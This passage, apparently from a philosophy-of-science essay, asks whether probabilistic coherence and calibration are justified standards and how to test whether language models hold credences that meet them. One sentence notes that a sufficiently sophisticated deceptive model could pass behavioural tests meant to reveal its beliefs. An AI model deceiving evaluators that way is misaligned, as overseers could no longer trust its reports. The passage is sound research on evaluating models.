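Elqayam and Evans leave room for one kind of "ought". They contrast "Poverty should not exist", which evaluates, with "You must take the second exit from the roundabout", which directs someone who wants to get somewhere. Their quarrel is with evaluation. Schurz builds his reply on the directing kind, using what he calls a means-end inference:

1. A is a goal worth pursuing.
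2. B is a necessary means to A, or the best one.
3. So B is worth pursuing as a means to A.

The conclusion gets its "ought" from the first line, which is a norm, so Hume's gap is not a problem. The second line is a fact that researchers can test. Schurz says the inference is valid because of the meanings of "means" and "goal", much as "this is round, so it has no edges" is valid because of the meaning of "round".

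The restriction to necessary or best means is important. A forecaster who wants never to miss a storm could achieve her goal by predicting one every day, but it doesn't follow that she should, since there may be better ways. Similarly, if Oaksford and Chater added "success in everyday life is a worthy goal" to their argument, they would still have to show that Bayesian reasoning is necessary for that success or brings more of it than the alternatives.

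A means-end inference supports a standard only for those who accept the goal. No experiment can establish the goal, and Schurz thinks scientists have to take it from elsewhere, such as politics or society as a whole. The choice of goal also determines what kind of evidence the second line needs.

| Goal | What would make coherence the right means | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Never hold credences that some others beat in every possible state | Every incoherent set is beaten in this way and no coherent set is | Proof |
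| Be accurate on the questions one actually faces | Coherent reasoners are more accurate on those questions than the available alternatives | Experiment |
| Be accurate at a cost one can afford | Effort spent on coherence buys more accuracy than the same effort spent elsewhere | Experiment |

Given a suitable scoring rule, the accuracy theorem settles only the first row, where an experiment would add nothing. But a developer who wants a model to give good answers cares about the other two rows.

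Schurz gives an example of credences that are coherent but poorly calibrated. A gambler thinks a normal die is as likely to land on six as not, and accepts bets on six at even odds. Her credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are coherent, but she loses about 67 cents per dollar staked on average, and she can lose her entire fortune without ever becoming incoherent. Schurz concludes that coherence is a minimal condition, and that credences are useful only if they are also tied to how often things happen.

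Elqayam and Evans do not accept accuracy as a goal for everyone. They prefer to call thinking rational if it helps people achieve their goals, whatever those are. Schurz replies that almost every goal requires accurate predictions, because anyone choosing between actions, whether a taxi driver or an environmentalist, has to predict what each would lead to. He admits an exception for beliefs that have effects of their own. For example, patients sleep better if they believe in a sleeping pill, and according to Schurz this effect accounts for more than half of a real pill's benefit.

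The fact that accuracy is useful does not by itself establish that a system should be accurate. Schurz and Hertwig (2019) acknowledge this in *Cognitive Success* and supply the missing norm, that it is generally good to help people attain their goals. They call this a relatively harmless moral intuition. The norm needs exceptions, since a more accurate system is also more useful to someone with bad goals.

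### Intuition or success

L. Jonathan Cohen's 1981 article "Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?" argues, by contrast, that rules of reasoning get their authority from our intuitions about which inferences are correct. We adjust general rules to fit our judgments about particular cases, and those judgments to fit the rules, until the two agree, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. If people persistently depart from a textbook rule, Cohen thought, they may have different intuitions from the experts, and experimenters "risk imputing fallacies where none exist".

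Cohen's view is attractive because we do reject proposed rules when they give absurd verdicts, and it's hard to see how we could recognize the absurdity without intuition. Schurz himself needs an intuition about which goals are worth pursuing, but he disagrees with Cohen about where intuition belongs. On what he calls an intuition-based account, we can appeal directly to the feeling that a rule such as Bayes' theorem is correct, whereas on a success-based account we can appeal to intuition only for the goal and have to show that the rule helps achieve it.

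Bishop and Trout (2005), in *The Pathologies of Standard Analytic Epistemology*, argue that intuition-based accounts face Hume's gap too. A philosopher who consults her considered judgments learns a fact about how people with her training judge, and others may judge differently. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich described a man who believes that his friend drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that a thief has taken the Buick and that she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Most Western participants said that he only believes she drives an American car, while most participants from East Asia and from India said that he really knows it. Bishop and Trout also point out that relativity violates our considered judgments about simultaneity, and that physicists were right not to reject it for that reason.

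Corner and Hahn (2012), in *Normative theories of argumentation*, ask what makes one norm better than another. They argue that if agreement alone made something a norm, all agreed norms would be equally good. They compare norms to a builder's square, the original meaning of the Latin *norma*. When a cut doesn't match the square, the builder corrects the cut, not the square, but the square is the wrong tool for someone who wants a curve. Corner and Hahn conclude that there are better grounds for a norm than agreement, and they favour Bayesian standards for judging arguments over a theory consisting of rules for conducting a debate.

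### Judging reasoning by its record

Bishop and Trout want to evaluate ways of reasoning by their results. Their best example is a rule that Lewis Goldberg published in 1965 for deciding whether a psychiatric patient is neurotic or psychotic. It adds three scores from a standard personality test, subtracts two others, and classifies the patient as psychotic if the result is 45 or more. On 861 patients the rule was right 70% of the time. The 29 clinical judges he compared it with were right 55% to 67% of the time, and those with doctorates did no better than the students. Bishop and Trout infer that clinicians making this diagnosis from the test ought to use the rule. This is a means-end inference, with correct diagnosis as the goal.

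Coherence is harder to evaluate in this way. Goldberg's rule gives an answer for every patient, so researchers can count how often it is right. Coherence only excludes some combinations of answers and leaves infinitely many others, so it has no track record of its own. Researchers have to compare methods that differ in coherence and in as little else as possible. Bayesian updating is closer to being a method, but it needs a starting credence, so its track record depends on that credence too. Calibration is a result that a method may or may not achieve.

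Formal systems of reasoning can also have records. Schurz and Hertwig describe a 2012 simulation in which Schurz and Thorn tested four systems for reasoning with rules that have exceptions, such as "birds normally fly". The program generated random probabilities for four yes-or-no features, gave each system four rules that held with probability 0.7 or more, and scored the further probabilities that the system derived from them. Schurz and Hertwig define a system's cognitive success as the share of questions it answers multiplied by its average score on those questions.

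| System | What it can infer from "birds fly" and "birds have wings" | Questions answered | Average score on those (0 to 1) | Cognitive success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | Birds that are male or not male fly | 1.0% | 0.92 | 0.009 |
| P | Birds with wings fly | 1.4% | 0.82 | 0.011 |
| Z | Male birds fly | 10.5% | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| QC | Things that don't fly are not birds | 22.9% | 0.08 | 0.018 |

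Each system can also draw the inferences listed above its own. System Z did best, and the ranking was the same under three other scoring rules. This comparison uses evidence to choose between formal systems, which Elqayam and Evans thought impossible, and it commits no fallacy because the goal is explicit. A different goal could change which system does best. Someone who needs to avoid errors above almost everything else would choose O, which rarely answers but is usually close when it does.

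Gerd Gigerenzer applies the same approach to people. In *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (2019), he argues that the axioms of rational choice have authority at most in "small worlds", where a person knows every possible state and every consequence of her actions. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms Gigerenzer has in mind, said that applying them fully to a game of chess or a picnic would be ridiculous. Chess has about $10^{120}$ possible games, and nobody can list everything that might happen at a picnic. Outside small worlds, Gigerenzer thinks we should ask which strategy works best in which environment. He calls this approach ecological rationality, describes it as a form of means-end reasoning, and accepts that it leads to recommendations.

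His best-known strategy is "take the best". To guess which of two German cities is larger, a person checks clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city is a capital or has a first-division soccer team. She decides by the first clue that distinguishes the cities and ignores the rest. Statistical regression weighs all the clues, and if it has data on every pair of cities, no other way of weighing and adding them does better. But with a small sample, regression also fits chance patterns in the sample, so "take the best" can predict new cases more accurately.

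In *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, Vranas (2000) defends the probability rules against Gigerenzer's earlier work. One dispute is about Linda, a fictional woman whose description suggests that she is a feminist. Many people find it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Gigerenzer suggested that there is nothing wrong with this, and that a norm needs a justification for each problem. Vranas answers that the betting and accuracy arguments apply to every statement whatever its content, so they already apply to statements about Linda.

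Vranas is right about this, but only for the goal the proofs address, which is to avoid credences that others beat in every state. For that goal, nobody needs to investigate Linda separately. Gigerenzer's later work is mostly about other goals, such as predicting well with little information, and for these the proofs can't replace a comparison of strategies. He also argues, based on a literature review he wrote with Arkes and Hertwig, that there is little evidence that incoherence harms people.

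Vranas also distinguishes explaining a violation from justifying it. In one experiment, participants read personality descriptions supposedly drawn at random from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. When a description contained no useful information, they typically put the chance that the person was an engineer at about 50%, not 30%. Gigerenzer and David Murray suggested that participants had reason to think the experimenters wouldn't include a description unless it was informative. Vranas replies that this might explain why they ignored the 30% without showing that they were right to. The same distinction applies to AI systems. Even if training on human text explains why a model is incoherent, that doesn't settle whether the model would do better if it were coherent.

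Vranas discusses calibration using an example from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A surgeon tells a patient that she is 99% confident he will recover fully, but she is right only 75% of the time when she says this. The patient has good reason to be upset. Gigerenzer objected that a few reasonable examples can't justify a general norm. Vranas grants this, but thinks the examples shift the burden of proof to those who doubt the norm. The surgeon example also shows why calibration matters, since the patient will base a decision on her number.

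### Whether the test assumes its own conclusion

A researcher who finds that coherent systems did better on 500 questions uses probability theory to judge whether the difference could be luck. She uses induction when she expects similar results on the next 500. If she is testing whether probabilistic standards are any good, she seems to be assuming that they are.

Schurz and Hertwig take circularity seriously because it is their main objection to reflective equilibrium. They compare two arguments. One is that induction has succeeded in the past, so by induction it will succeed in the future. The other is that counterinduction (expecting the opposite of what the past suggests) has failed in the past, so by counterinduction it will succeed in the future. Both arguments have the same structure, so if that structure justified induction, it would also justify counterinduction.

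The researcher relies on probability in her own reasoning, but she is testing whether coherence helps the AI system, and her statistics don't determine the answer. She could follow every rule of probability and find that the incoherent systems were more accurate. Builders similarly use a square to test itself. They draw a line along one arm, flip the square over and draw the line again from the same point. If the two lines don't coincide, its angle isn't 90 degrees. Corner and Hahn likewise note that some circular patterns of support are harmless from a probabilistic point of view. No experiment, including this one, could convince someone who rejects induction altogether.

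The scoring rule is a more serious source of circularity. Suppose a model gives a statement 0.11 and its negation 0.42, as Qwen did on average for one label, and a researcher moves both numbers to the nearest coherent pair, 0.345 and 0.655. This lowers the total squared error on the two answers by about 0.11. The reduction follows from the accuracy theorem and occurs whether the statement is true or false, so it is not empirical evidence for coherence.

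To learn something, she needs a measure whose result isn't settled in advance. For instance, she could score only the answer about the statement itself. The repair lowers that answer's penalty from 0.79 to 0.43 if the statement is true but raises it from 0.01 to 0.12 if the statement is false, so whether the repair helps depends on the facts. She could also count how many decisions based on the answers turn out well.

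### Whether success carries over

Goldberg tested his rule on 861 patients, and it might do worse in another hospital. More generally, Schurz cites mathematical results showing that no method of prediction is best in every environment. If so, no experiment could show that a way of reasoning is best everywhere.

Supporters of ecological rationality agree that no method is best in every environment, and try to work out which method suits which environment. Schurz argues that they can't have a complete list of pairings, because "use the method on the list" would then be the best method in every environment, which the mathematics rules out. Their partial lists aren't fully reliable. They recommend "take the best" when clues largely repeat one another, but Schurz and Thorn constructed environments of this kind in which weighing all the clues works better, and environments with independent clues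 in which "take the best" works better. People also often can't tell which environment they are in, or notice when it has changed.

Schurz's solution is for a person with several prediction methods to track how well each is doing and combine their predictions, giving more weight to the more successful ones. Copying whichever method is currently ahead isn't good enough, since the lead may keep changing and each method may start doing badly just when she switches to it. But with one way of setting the weights, she will provably do at least as well in the long run as the best of her methods, whatever the environment, though she may do slightly worse in the short run.

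Schurz and Hertwig describe a test on 1,514 Australian football matches, with forecasts from 1,071 people. A strategy that weighted forecasters by their past success scored 0.579 per match, compared with 0.554 for the best single forecaster. The strategy's guarantee covers only the methods its user has access to. It also requires the user to find out which predictions came true, so it doesn't help with questions whose answers nobody ever learns.

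An experiment that supports coherence or Bayesian updating as a standard does so for questions like the ones it used. To extend the result, researchers have to test other kinds of questions and keep checking as conditions change.

### Standards as design requirements

The developers of an AI system decide what it is for, so they can adopt a standard such as coherence or calibration as a design requirement, as an engineer adopts a load limit for a bridge. They only have to claim that a system with this property serves its purpose better, not that the standard is the correct way to think. Elqayam and Evans accept this directing "ought". A psychologist who says that people ought to be coherent has to explain where that goal comes from, because nobody designed human reasoning.

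In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) proposes eight requirements for how an AI system weighs evidence, treats sources and expresses confidence. They include calibration, openness to revision, and giving stable judgments when someone rephrases a question without changing its content. Loi models them on Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022 for training an AI system on written principles about harm and honesty.

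Loi's main evidence is an experiment on how AI systems rate arguments from different sources. One of the systems, GPT-6 Sol, gave an argument about national security a mean strength of 0.359 when the prompt attributed it to the anti-war group CODEPINK, and 0.639 when the prompt attributed it to College Republicans. An argument about civil rights scored 0.742 and 0.721. So the effect of the source depended on the argument. In an earlier and smaller audit, another model wrote in one conversation that an argument's strength shouldn't depend on who makes it, and in another that it is important to consider the source.

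These results don't determine which policy is right, and Loi doesn't claim that they do. A developer might require an AI system to ignore sources. Loi accepts this requirement for mathematical proofs, which one can check without knowing who wrote them. But much of what people tell an AI system is testimony that it can't check, so the source is evidence. An organization that argues against its usual position, and significantly harms its own interests by doing so, may deserve more trust on that point. Ignoring sources would therefore help with proofs but discard useful information about testimony, much as Gigerenzer would expect.

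Loi decides which requirements to adopt by asking whether anyone who wants shared inquiry to go well could reasonably reject them. A system that overstates its confidence fails this test because it misleads people, and one that hedges constantly fails because people need guidance they can use. The reasoning is only partly means-end, since Loi also cares about who bears the burden of a bad policy. But it relies on facts that researchers can check, such as whether people make better decisions when they see calibrated probabilities than when they see inflated ones. Loi argues for calibration without measuring this, and leaves for later the work of turning the principles into standards that auditors can apply.

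A system can also meet a requirement without serving the requirement's purpose. If a developer required only calibration, the system could end up like the forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain every day, which doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

Loi's requirements apply to what a system writes and how it rates arguments, and Loi says explicitly that they don't presuppose that the system has beliefs. This is enough for calibration, since one can compare stated probabilities with outcomes whether or not the system has beliefs. But the accuracy argument for coherence is about an agent's credences. A developer who wants to apply it to the system itself, not just to its stated probabilities, has to show that the system has credences.

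## Whether AI systems have degrees of belief to test

An AI system that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation is irrational only if the requirement of coherence applies to it. So we first need to know whether the system believes anything, and whether the two numbers measure how strongly it believes each statement.

### What makes a state a belief

Hofweber and colleagues begin by distinguishing believing from imagining. A cook who doesn't run a French restaurant can imagine that she does without making a mistake. If she believes it, her belief is defective just because it is false, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen. On this view, truth is the standard by which beliefs succeed or fail.

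A model that has only learned to predict text would then have no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that its internal states represent the world. But training shapes those states only to improve the model's predictions. A simplified, false picture of the world might do that better than a true one, and in that case its falsity would not be a defect. The training text also contradicts itself, so coherence could make the model worse at predicting it.

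Most language models then go through further training, in which developers adjust the model to produce more of the answers that people rate highly. If the raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states also come to help it produce true statements. Hofweber and colleagues think this can turn those states into beliefs. Connecting a model to a camera or training it on text chosen for being true might do the same. The accuracy argument for coherence would then apply to the model as it does to a person. They don't think Bayesian updating applies to language models yet, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. A document in the prompt seems a reasonable candidate, though, since they accept that people get evidence from what others tell them.

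Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false. Deriving a state's standard from its training raises another problem. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, criticize the related argument that language models can't know anything because they only predict text. They point out that evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people track the truth about many things as a means to that end. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that tracking the truth is not the same as having truth as a standard. But if selection alone set the standard, a human belief would be correct whenever it helped someone reproduce, which seems wrong.

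Even if coherence applies to a model with further training, an incoherent answer is hard to interpret, because the model may be irrational or may have accurately learned from contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues propose to distinguish these explanations by training a new model on text whose degree of incoherence researchers control. In their early results, the model's probabilities were about as incoherent as its training text.

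In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) compared a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, before and after its further training. They asked the model separately about an event and its complement, and read off the probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) for the answer options. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.116 before the further training and 0.800 afterwards. Hofweber and colleagues hold that only the later version could be irrational, and by this measure it looks extremely irrational. But when Chen and Li changed the order of "yes" and "no" along with the labels attached to them, the difference fell to 0.440. A belief about the event shouldn't depend on how the options are laid out, so much of the original 0.800 probably came from the way the probabilities were read off.

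### From token probabilities to a credence

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, whereas a credence is about whether a statement is true. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two through their Minimal Assent Connection, which is based on how likely the model is to agree when asked "Is it the case that $p$?"

The probability of the word "yes" would be too low, because the model can also agree by writing "sure" or "indeed". So they add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, which gives $as(p)$. This is still too low, because the model might reply that it can't discuss such matters. They therefore also add up the ways of disagreeing, $ds(p)$, and define the credence as

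$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

If a model agrees with a claim with probability 0.54, disagrees with probability 0.06 and avoids the question with probability 0.40, its credence in the claim is $0.54/(0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9$.

A model can be incoherent under this definition. Its credence in not-$p$ comes from a separate question, so its credences in $p$ and not-$p$ need not sum to 1. Hofweber and colleagues think the two should sum to 1, but they treat this as a requirement of rationality rather than part of the definition of credence. They restrict the definition to models that don't lie, because they take a model's answers at face value.

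Keeling and Street consider a formula of the same form and reject it. The formula ignores replies such as "triangle" because they express no attitude to the statement, but it also ignores "probably" and "unlikely", which do. Including them would raise another problem, because there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into a single number.

Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged answers so that researchers can check whether a model's hedging matches its credence. That aim is sensible, but the formula can give strange results. If two models each answer "yes" with probability 0.09 and "no" with probability 0.01, the formula gives both a credence of 0.9, even if the first writes "probably" the rest of the time and the second writes "unlikely".

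A model can also give different token probabilities after two questions that mean the same thing, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed ..." Keeling and Street see no principled reason to take the model's credence from one rather than the other.

### Doubts about the other readouts

When a model writes "75%", software has drawn that answer at random from several the model could have given, each with its own probability. Keeling and Street conclude that a single written number can't directly indicate a credence. Asking many times and looking at the spread of answers deals with this, but the spread depends on settings that the user chooses. One of them, called temperature, controls how strongly the software favours the likeliest tokens. If the network gives token $k$ a score $x_k$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

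$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}.$$

Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time at temperature 1. It would answer "yes" 94% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 67% of the time at temperature 2. Changing the temperature doesn't change what the model learned, so these frequencies can't all be its credence.

Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from all possible tokens. They say this removes the distortion but doesn't explain why the spread of answers would reflect a credence. They also think it is an open question whether language models have credences. In their view, a credence is a real mental state that helps cause behaviour, and credences might best explain some abilities of language models, such as finding their way around a described space. But statistical patterns in language might explain the same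 abilities.

Some evidence comes from probes, which are small separate networks trained to predict, from a model's internal activity as it processes a sentence, whether the sentence is true. Probes do better than chance, but Keeling and Street reply that a probe would also succeed if it picked up desires that happened to be correlated with the truth. And a state that marks statements as true or false need not come in degrees, the way a credence does.

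### Conditions for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein are more hopeful about looking for beliefs inside a model. They note that we can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting her choose which one will earn her a dollar if it happens. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can inspect every number inside many models, change some of those numbers and observe the effect on the output, which they can't do with people.

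Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics, and use, which means that the model relies on the state to produce its output. The use condition partly answers Keeling and Street's worry about probes, because it excludes information that is merely present in the model, like information in a dictionary.

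The other conditions make coherence harder to test. If coherence is part of what makes a state a belief, severe incoherence is evidence that the model has no belief there rather than an irrational one. If researchers count only accurate and coherent states as beliefs, they can't use those states to show that coherence and accuracy are correlated. The conditions come in degrees, so a somewhat incoherent state can still be a belief. But a researcher testing coherence should identify beliefs by something other than coherence, such as their influence on what the model does.

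### Probabilities and choices

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for that influence without paying the model or assuming it has particular preferences. They gave four models descriptions of patients in four medical tasks, such as diagnosing heart disease or diabetes. In one conversation they asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to say.

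If the stated probability is the model's credence, it should reflect all the information about the patient's condition that affects the model's decision. If, among patients given a 30% probability of illness, those the model diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions used information that the stated probability left out. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should also shift towards actions that are better when the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model's behaviour passes both tests exactly when some roughly rational agent could hold the stated probabilities as credences and behave in the same way. The agent can have almost any preferences and can choose with some randomness.

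All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but the better models' decisions added little information about the patient's condition beyond their stated probabilities. When Yamin and colleagues predicted the condition from the stated probability, adding the model's decision reduced the squared error by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. On the second test, only Llama on the fever task clearly failed.

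Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models obeyed the law of total probability. The models were substantially less coherent than a statistical baseline, and those that did well on the tests of choice didn't necessarily do well on this one. A model's numbers can therefore guide its choices much as credences would and still be incoherent, so researchers can use choices to look for beliefs and test the coherence of those beliefs separately. Passing the tests of choice doesn't prove that a model has credences, though, and Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass.

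Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 responses about each case, consisting of one written probability, two ratings and 13 decisions. The cases were about kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf. For each case, Smolin and Wilder used some of the responses to infer a single hidden number between 0 and 1, then used that number to predict the other responses. For highly capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, using the written probability alone kept over 90% of this advantage over guessing.

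Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model should make the same choice whether it is told to act when the probability is above one third, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often needed more confidence when the problem was worded as a bet, while the strongest model showed little such difference. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that don't correspond directly to probabilities. If so, a weak model may report incoherent probabilities even when its underlying beliefs are coherent.

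Many interpretationists would say that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it predicts its actions well enough. On that view, these results are direct evidence that the standard applies. Keeling and Street would want evidence about what causes the behaviour, and Hofweber and colleagues would ask whether the state behind it aims at truth. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their predictions and still deny that the models have beliefs.

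It is also unclear whether a belief belongs to the model or to one conversation with it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So if a researcher asks about a statement in one conversation and its negation in another, the two probabilities could fail to sum to 1 even if each conversation is coherent on its own.

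### One model, two verdicts

Li and colleagues sent each question separately, but they turned off Qwen's reasoning, so that explanation doesn't account for the incoherence they found. Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities were more than twice as far from summing to 1 as the probabilities it wrote out, and the probabilities from Jev, the model trained to return them, were closer to 1 in total than either. Li and colleagues then checked whether something other than incoherence could explain the gap between Jev and Qwen's token probabilities.

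One possibility is noise, since Jev gives slightly different answers when someone repeats a question. Li and colleagues asked it every question twice and estimated that a perfectly coherent system with the same noise would miss by 0.013. Jev's actual miss is about five times as large, so it is incoherent as well as noisy. Another possibility is confidence, since a system whose answers are all close to 0 or 1 has little room to miss and can look coherent just by being confident. Li and colleagues therefore compared the systems on pairs where both gave the statement similar probabilities. The last possibility is double negatives, since one of the labels is "contradiction" and a model could easily misread "the label is not contradiction".

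| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Jev's average miss | Qwen's average miss, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 480 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| All, averaging Jev's two answers | 480 | 0.063 | 0.293 |
| Similar probabilities for the statement | 253 | 0.028 | 0.257 |
| No double negatives | 320 | 0.057 | 0.385 |

The gap remains in every check and is larger without the double negatives. Li and colleagues didn't test ordinary rewording, but they did ask about the alternatives to a label in two ways, as "not X" and as "Y or Z". Jev's answers to the two versions differed by 0.060, about as much as its answers' sum differed from 1, so some of the apparent failure of logic may be sensitivity to phrasing.

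Qwen's two readouts differ in the direction of the error as well as its size. Judging by its token probabilities, Qwen rejects both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs and accepts both in 4. Judging by its written answers, it rejects both in 10 pairs and accepts both in 47. Whether Qwen appears to accept too few statements or too many therefore depends on the readout. The written answers are also coarse, with 0.95 and 0.05 making up 70% of them.

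Calibration depends on the readout too. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five models on four sets of questions. They kept each model's answer and written confidence fixed, and measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. This probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. They also compared the calibration of token probability and written confidence, using the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers. Changing the prompt reversed which was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Token probability is therefore a single readout only when the researcher specifies the text that comes before the answer.

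A finding that "Qwen is incoherent" or "this model is well calibrated" is therefore incomplete, because the researcher has tested a model together with a readout. To draw a conclusion about the model's credences, she needs a reason to think that this readout measures them, or a result that holds across several readouts. Qwen's answers are incoherent under both of Li and colleagues' readouts, which is some reason to think the model is incoherent, but the kind and degree of incoherence differ between the two. The same caution applies to evidence about whether a standard is worth meeting, since coherent answers may be more accurate under one readout but not under another.

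### Standards for numbers people act on

Someone who uses an AI system's probabilities may not care whether they express beliefs. A weather simulation has no beliefs, yet we can still check whether its forecasts are calibrated.

Keeling and Street consider whether researchers who talk about a model's confidence might mean only useful numbers of this kind. They think most researchers mean more than that, because many want models to be honest, and a model could give calibrated answers by imitating a calibrated person. That is a good reason to care whether a model has credences when the goal is honesty, but a hospital that wants reliable risk estimates doesn't need the model to have them.

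Coherence can also apply to such numbers. A user who adopts 0.7 and 0.6 as her own betting prices is open to a Dutch book, whatever happens inside the system. The accuracy theorem also holds here, because it is about sets of numbers. The premise about value is now that the user wants accurate numbers, rather than that the system's beliefs aim at truth.

Chen and Li tested outputs in this way, using small invented populations for which they could calculate the correct probability exactly. In one case it was 0.694, but Jev gave 0.84 when asked a yes-or-no question about the event and 0.97 when asked to choose between two options. Suppose a wrong answer loses 1 point and declining to answer loses 0.10, so that answering is worthwhile only at a probability of at least 0.9. A user who relied on the 0.84 would decline and lose 0.10 points, while one who relied on the 0.97 would answer yes and lose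 0.306 on average. The form of the question changed the decision in 32.8% of 1,000 such problems.

Making the two numbers agree doesn't necessarily help. Their average, 0.905, has a better expected Brier score than one of the two picked at random. But it is just above 0.9, so the user would answer yes and again lose 0.306, compared with about 0.203 when picking at random. Over all 1,000 problems, averaging led to a smaller loss than picking at random (0.099 against 0.134) but a slightly larger one than always using the yes-or-no question (0.097). The two numbers can also agree and both be wrong. Depending on the system, the disagreement between the two question forms accounted for only 11% to 52% of their average error.

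## Testing whether coherence goes with accuracy

For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. But a developer chooses a method for producing answers, not the credences themselves, and a method that gives more coherent answers may give less accurate ones. Whether more coherent answers are also more accurate depends on the methods available, so researchers have to test this by experiment.

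### Why coherence could cost accuracy

*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* starts from Gigerenzer's "take the best", a rule that stops at the first clue that distinguishes two cities. The rule's weakness is that one clue at the top of the list outweighs any number of clues below it. Thorstad considers a repair that goes down the list, gives a point to whichever city each clue favours, and stops when one city leads by two. He expects this to be more accurate because requiring ever larger leads eventually amounts to counting all the clues, which often predicts about as well as statistical regression.

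Suppose there are three cities and five clues, and a higher number suggests a larger city.

| Clue, most reliable first | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Between A and B, the first clue is a tie, B wins the second and A wins the other three, so A ends up two points ahead. B beats C by two points after four clues. But C wins the first two clues against A, so the count stops there with C ahead. The judge thinks that A is larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. At most two of these can be true, so her credences in them are incoherent if they sum to more than 2, as they do if each is above two thirds.

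Take the best never produces a cycle like this. It ranks C first, then B, then A, while counting all five clues gives the reverse order. If that reverse order is the true one, take the best is coherent but wrong about all three pairs, and the incoherent rule is right about two of them.

Counting every clue would be both coherent and accurate here, so the tradeoff between coherence and accuracy exists only for someone without the resources to check them all. It therefore doesn't conflict with the accuracy theorem, which does not include the effort of checking.

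He names two sources of the tradeoff, one of which is strategic variety. No shortcut works everywhere, so a reasoner with several does better, but two shortcuts can give conflicting answers to the same question. For example, a woman buying cereal for her aunt might work out carefully which brand her aunt would prefer, then rely on memory for months while that brand shrinks its boxes and raises its price. When she works it out again, she changes her mind. Her new judgment conflicts with the last one she made from memory, although nothing about the cereals changed between the two. If she had applied one crude rule every week, she would have stayed consistent but kept buying the worse cereal.

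The other source is cognitive complexity. A sophisticated method has to ration its effort, so it treats similar questions differently. For example, it may stop counting after two clues for one pair of cities but count five for another. Thorstad uses this in *Accuracy and Coherence* to explain why incoherence is a noteworthy finding in rats but not in humans.

These examples show how a tradeoff between coherence and accuracy can arise. Thorstad says it arises often but not always, and he doesn't measure how often. Language models seem like good candidates for this tradeoff, since they recall some answers and calculate others.

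### Asking for a probability and for its parts

Potash measured coherence and accuracy on the same questions. One of them is about whether a fictional textile plant will close. The model reads that 65% of news sources are careful and get 85% of their reports right, that the rest get 55% right, how some of the sources have done in the past, and what three of them now report about the plant. It has to infer whether one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. The correct probability for that is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the law of total probability gives

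$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

Potash asks for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. The residual is the gap between the direct answer and the answer $D$ that the model's own parts imply, in log-odds:

$$r = \ln\frac{\hat P(X)}{1-\hat P(X)} - \ln\frac{D}{1-D}.$$

If a model gives 0.40 directly and its probabilities for the parts imply 0.307, the residual in log-odds is $-0.41 + 0.81 = 0.40$, or 0.41 before rounding. On the log-odds scale, a step from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%.

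Other questions are about which of three faults a machine has, or whether a claim made up of several smaller claims is true. Some give every number, and others use only words such as "usually". Another set, about batteries, covers what would happen if someone imposed a treatment instead of observing it. Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts.

A residual can come from an unstable answer as well as from an inconsistent one. Potash therefore put some questions in three wordings. Residuals of 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 would average to zero, which suggests noise, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 would suggest that the model's judgments really conflict. An average of three noisy numbers is still somewhat noisy, so Potash subtracts a third of the noise variance $\sigma^2$:

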